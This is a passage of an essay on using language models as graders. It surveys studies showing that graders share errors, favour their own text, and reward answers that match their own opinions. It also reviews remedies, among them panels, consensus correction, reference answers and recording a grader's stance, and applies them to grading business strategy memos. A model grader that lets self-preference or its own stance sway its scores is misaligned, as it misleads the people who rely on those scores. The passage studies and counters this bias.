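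On two of Kohli's three main datasets, the best single grader beat the panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 points, and on the third they tied. This comparison slightly favours single graders, because nobody knows in advance which one will be best. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) similarly found that no jury was significantly better than the best single grader on any of seven test sets. It also tested a different kind of grader, a decision model called Jev. In 82 of 83 cases where Jev was confidently wrong, a jury of three language models gave the same wrong answer.

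Newer graders are more accurate, but they share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. Choosing graders from different companies hardly helped, since the average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models.

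Some of this correlation may come from wrong labels in the answer key, since all graders that judge a mislabeled pair correctly are marked wrong on it. If 4% of labels were wrong and two graders independently misjudged 4% of the pairs, both would appear to be about 92% accurate and their errors would correlate at 0.46. Hossain and colleagues checked the effect of wrong labels, but on ten much weaker graders, for which the effect matters less.

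Adding more independent graders to a panel helps little if they are often wrong. The errors of leading models and small open ones correlated at only 0.07, so adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet this panel of 11 was right on 91.5% of pairs, while the three leading models alone were right on 93.3%.

These studies show that graders from different companies can make the same errors, but not how much of the shared error comes from shared beliefs, because none of them measured the graders' positions. Hossain and colleagues also found that the average correlation can fall while the majority becomes less reliable, if the errors are concentrated in one group of graders. A company could see a low average correlation and still have a panel in which three of five members share an opinion and decide every vote.

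### Agreement among models and agreement with people

People often take agreement between graders as a sign that their scores are sound. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Five models and three people scored each answer. The table gives the average correlations between their scores.

| Criterion | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
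|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two criteria, two models agreed as much as two people did, but a model and a person agreed only 58% to 66% as much. Models came much closer to people on task quality, which depends on requirements that a grader can check.

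Averaging more graders helped only up to a point. Mukherjee and colleagues compared averages of one to five graders with the mean score of two people, then extrapolated to an unlimited number of graders. For linguistic acceptability, the limit is a correlation of about 0.40, converted from the angles they report, while a third person reached 0.43. For hallucinations, the figures are 0.43 and 0.44, a difference too small to support much of a conclusion when the limit is extrapolated from five graders. Still, an average should easily beat one person, because averaging removes noise that a single person's scores contain. On task quality, an average of only two graders did beat one person.

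A second dataset, of health advice, is close to the memo example. Two of the three models that wrote the answers also served as graders, so Mukherjee and colleagues checked whether graders favoured answers from their own family, and found no sign that they did. But when graders chose the better of two answers from this dataset, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.445 with each other and only 0.128 with people. The graders may share a standard for good answers rather than a position on health, but in either case a company that checked only for self-preference would miss their shared departure from human judgement.

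### Correcting a grader towards the consensus

Some methods treat the panel's average as the target and correct each grader towards it. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AI conference AAAI, describes one such method. It starts from Elo ratings, which come from chess and give a winner more points for beating a stronger opponent. Ten models answered the same questions and graded each other's answers two at a time, so each model received a rating from every grader.

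For each pair of answers, a small neural network sets how far the ratings move and softens the grader's verdict. Its inputs measure how similar the two answers are to each other and to the answer the grader would give. Training moves each grader's ratings towards the average of all ten graders, without using human labels.

The researchers then applied the trained network to 100 new open-ended questions, for which they had human preferences:

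| Method | Spread between graders (rating points) | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Elo | 193.95 | 0.651 |
| UDA | 70.97 | 0.812 |
| UDA without the grader's own answer | 65.64 | 0.510 |

Before the UDA correction, graders rated themselves from 21% below to 56% above the average score from the other graders. Afterwards the range was from 15% below to 4% above, so extreme self-preference largely disappeared. But the plain average of the ten graders' scores had a correlation of 0.89 with people's ratings. A company that can afford to run all ten would do better to average them, and UDA makes most sense for a company that can run only one.

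The last row of the table shows the risk of making consensus among graders a goal. When the graders did not have their own answers as input, they agreed with each other even more but with people much less. Zhang and colleagues call this a "false consensus".

The method cannot detect a position that most graders share. Its justification is a simplified model in which each grader's bias moves part of the way towards the average bias. In an example with ten graders of the strategy memos, eight favour the memo for entry by 1.5 points, its author favours it by 2.1, and one grader with no opinion on entry favours neither side, so the average bias is 1.41. If every grader moves halfway towards that average, the author's bias falls to about 1.8, but the neutral grader's rises from 0 to 0.7 and the average stays at 1.41.

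Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that UDA could reinforce a bias shared by the majority, such as a preference for long answers. Their proof guarantees only that the graders' total bias does not increase. When all the biases point the same way, as here, the total does not decrease either. UDA may work better against an opinion that only one grader holds, because similarity to the grader's own answer reflects what an answer says as well as its style.

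Correcting grades against human labels avoids this problem if the labellers do not share the graders' opinion. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, reports a test of 14 graders that tended to accept invalid outputs. A majority vote reduced the largest error only from 17.6% to 14.8%, but a correction fitted to five sets of human-labelled outputs reduced it to 1.2%. The labelling took about 200 hours, and the test concerned leniency rather than opinions.

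### Reference answers, instructions and written reasoning

A reference answer gives the grader a standard other than its own opinion. In an early test, *Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) had three models answer 300 questions and then grade all the answers against references. On two sets of factual questions, the share of answers that the graders' majority accepted was within three percentage points of the share that three people accepted. The match was worse on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. There the graders accepted 48% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers, and the people 55%.

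A reference should reduce the own-text effect, because a grader that compares two texts for meaning is less able to reward style. Badshah and Sajjad did not run the same test without references, so their results cannot show by how much. A reference reduces the stance agreement effect only if the grader follows it. Many of the graders that Lee and colleagues tested did not follow references that contradicted their beliefs, although GPT-5 nearly always did. The memos have no reference. The company could write one, but then the grader would reward agreement with whoever wrote it.

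Telling a grader to ignore whether it agrees is easy, but in tests by Zahraei and colleagues, this did little to reduce the effect of agreement and sometimes increased it.

Written reasoning can improve accuracy and reduce self-preference, but it can also increase stance agreement. In Soumik's tests on LLMBar, step-by-step analysis raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74% to 87%. In the study by Roytburg and colleagues, it usually reduced self-preference measured against stand-ins. But in the tests by Zahraei and colleagues, reasoning often increased the stance agreement effect. A team that measured only accuracy would adopt written reasoning and might not notice that its grader had become more partial on disputed questions.

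In the table, "tested" means that an experiment supports the entry, and "inferred" means that it follows from the definitions or from related results.

| Remedy | Own-text effect | Stance agreement effect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader from another company | Removed if it wrote none of the answers (inferred) | Remains where the new grader shares the opinion (inferred) |
| Hidden authorship | Removes the effect of labels (tested), but not of style (inferred) | No change (inferred) |
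| Altered wording | Reduced by synonyms (tested) | Remains, because the position is the same (inferred) |
| Panel of graders | Diluted by graders that wrote none of the answers (inferred) | Remains if members share the opinion (inferred); shared errors persist (tested) |
| Correction towards consensus | Extreme self-ratings shrink (tested) | A shared position remains and can spread to neutral graders (inferred) |
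| Reference answers | Probably reduced (inferred) | Small if the grader follows the reference, large in many older graders (tested) |
| Instruction to ignore agreement | Probably no change (inferred) | Not reliably reduced, sometimes increased (tested) |
| Written reasoning | Usually reduced, though the test may include some agreement (tested) | Increased in 40% of conditions (tested) |

### Removing agreement where the grader is right

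A team that has learned about the stance agreement effect can make the opposite mistake and try to stop agreement from affecting grades on every kind of question. Suppose a grader compares 100 pairs of equally well-written answers to factual questions, with one right and one wrong answer in each pair. If it holds the correct belief on 90 of the questions, it will choose 90 right answers by following its beliefs. If the team trains it to ignore the answers' conclusions, it will have to guess and will get about 50 right.

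Nobody appears to have trained stance agreement out of a grader and measured how much accuracy was lost. Soumik's study shows a similar loss from a simpler remedy, the common rule of recording a tie when a verdict changes with the order of the answers. On LLMBar, where one answer is always clearly better, this rule lowered the accuracy of all five graders. GPT-4o fell from 73.4% to 62.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 83.5% to 76.0%. The graders had almost no preference for either position when the two answers were identical, so the rule removed little bias and turned many correct verdicts into ties.

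Removing the effect of a grader's agreement with a response's stance improves grading only where the grader's belief is a worse guide than whatever it would use instead. The belief is an excellent guide to whether bleach cures COVID-19, but it may be little better than a guess about whether a particular company should enter a particular market. The team therefore has to sort its questions before choosing a remedy, and correct for agreement only where the question is open or the criteria deliberately leave truth out.

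Mistaking self-preference for stance agreement also wastes effort. If a grader favours its own news summaries, which take no position, adding graders with different political leanings will do little to correct the bias. It would be better to use a grader that wrote neither of the summaries being compared.

### Finding out where the grader stands

To address the stance agreement effect, the company should first record the grader's position, before the grader sees any memo. Asking once is not enough, because the models that Radharapu and colleagues tested often gave a neutral answer and then took sides when they graded. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* describes a more demanding procedure, in which a simulated user talks to the model for five turns. A grader then labels the model's position as agreement, disagreement, neutrality or refusal, and has to quote the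 evidence. A model that endorses the claim only after several turns of pressure still counts as agreeing.

Pressure may also make a model adopt the user's opinion, so the company would need to repeat the conversation with a user who presses for the opposite view. Researchers have tested this kind of procedure as a measure of opinion, but not as a way to predict grades on business advice. The best evidence that a recorded position is useful comes from Lee and colleagues' work on factual questions, where grading failed mainly when the reference answer contradicted the grader's own.

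The next step is to give the grader matched arguments for both sides. Zahraei and colleagues have already used paired essays and debate speeches to measure the effect. For the memos, one model other than the grader should write both sides, so that authorship cannot influence the gap. Outside readers would then need to confirm that the two memos are equally good.

The company can also report scores separately for memos the grader agrees with and memos it disagrees with. Suppose it compares two writing models of equal skill, neither of them the grader. Model A recommends entry in 80% of its memos and model B in 40%. With scores of 7.4 for entry and 5.9 against, their averages are:

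A: 0.8 × 7.4 + 0.2 × 5.9 = 7.1

B: 0.4 × 7.4 + 0.6 × 5.9 = 6.5

Model A leads by 0.6 points only because it shares the grader's opinion more often. When scores are reported separately by whether the answer agrees with the grader, the two models tie at 7.4 for answers that agree and 5.9 for those that disagree. The company cannot tell from this breakdown whether entry is right, and if it is, model A may deserve some of its lead. But readers can see how much of the ranking depends on that question. The method is simple arithmetic, and no study appears to have tested whether it leads to better decisions.

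### Graders with different views and narrower criteria

If every available grader has opinions, the company can choose graders whose opinions differ. Khetan and Khetan (2026) did this in *PoliticsBench* to score the political values that models express in role-play. They used early results to pick Grok 4.1 as the grader furthest to the right, GPT-4.1 mini as the furthest to the left and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as one in between, then averaged the three graders' scores. The scores agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.84 to 0.91.

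The graders also shared a lean, giving an answer written to be balanced an average score of 15.5 on a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left). The answer may not have been perfectly balanced, since the score depends on who wrote it and how. But the range of models available as graders was already narrow. Seven of the eight models that Khetan and Khetan tested leaned left, and Grok's slight lean to the right was not statistically significant. A panel that covers the range of commercial models may cover only part of the range of human opinion. *PoliticsBench* illustrates choosing graders by position but doesn't test it, because the graders identified values instead of scoring quality and were not compared with an unbalanced panel.

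How a company combines the graders also matters. Suppose three graders favour the memo for entry by 1.5 points and two favour the memo against it by the same amount. The average gap is (3 × 1.5 − 2 × 1.5) ÷ 5, or 0.3, so most of the disagreement cancels out. In a vote, the memo for entry wins 3–2, and it would still win 3–2 if every argument for it were worse. With equal numbers on each side, the average gap would be zero. This kind of balance suits only open questions, because on a settled question the company would have to include graders that are wrong.

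The last remedy is to ask the grader about criteria that do not depend on the conclusion. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and detail. When two graders chose different overall winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. They agreed much less on factual accuracy (64.2%), correctness of the final answer (66.0%) and quality of strategy (68.4%), where random choices would give 50%. A grader's opinion about the answer matters most on these attributes, and disagreements about a strategy memo are almost entirely about the quality of the strategy.

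Cao and colleagues then kept the attribute judgements and learned new weights for them from human and benchmark labels. Average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, though the gain was only 4 points without one unusually predictable dataset. The weights make a grader's priorities visible and adjustable, but they do not remove a shared opinion from the attribute judgements. Two graders that both favour entry could both find the memo for entry clearer. A narrow question such as "does the memo estimate the cost of leaving the market?" leaves less room for a shared opinion to affect the answer than "is the memo persuasive?"

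### Strategic advice with no answer key

These remedies suggest that the company with the memos should use a model that wrote neither one to check whether the arithmetic is right, whether the conclusions follow from the stated assumptions, and whether each memo answers the main objection to it. Someone can verify the answers to these questions, even though no one can verify the choice between entry and staying out in the same way. The same model should also grade a matched pair of memos so that the company knows how far the model's scores shift with the recommendation.

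The company should not base its choice on the grader's total score. It can ask which assumption the two memos disagree on, for example whether the largest competitor will cut its prices, and have people who know the market judge that assumption. These people should come from both sides of the question, because human readers also confuse the quality of an argument with their own opinion of it, as the experiments Hedrih describes found. Each memo can also include forecasts with dates, such as sales after six months, so that the company can check them and give more weight next time to whoever forecast better.

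No experiment has tested these steps together on business advice. If the grader, the panel and the readers all lean towards entry, the company can also commission the best possible memo against entry and have its author question the others' assumptions.
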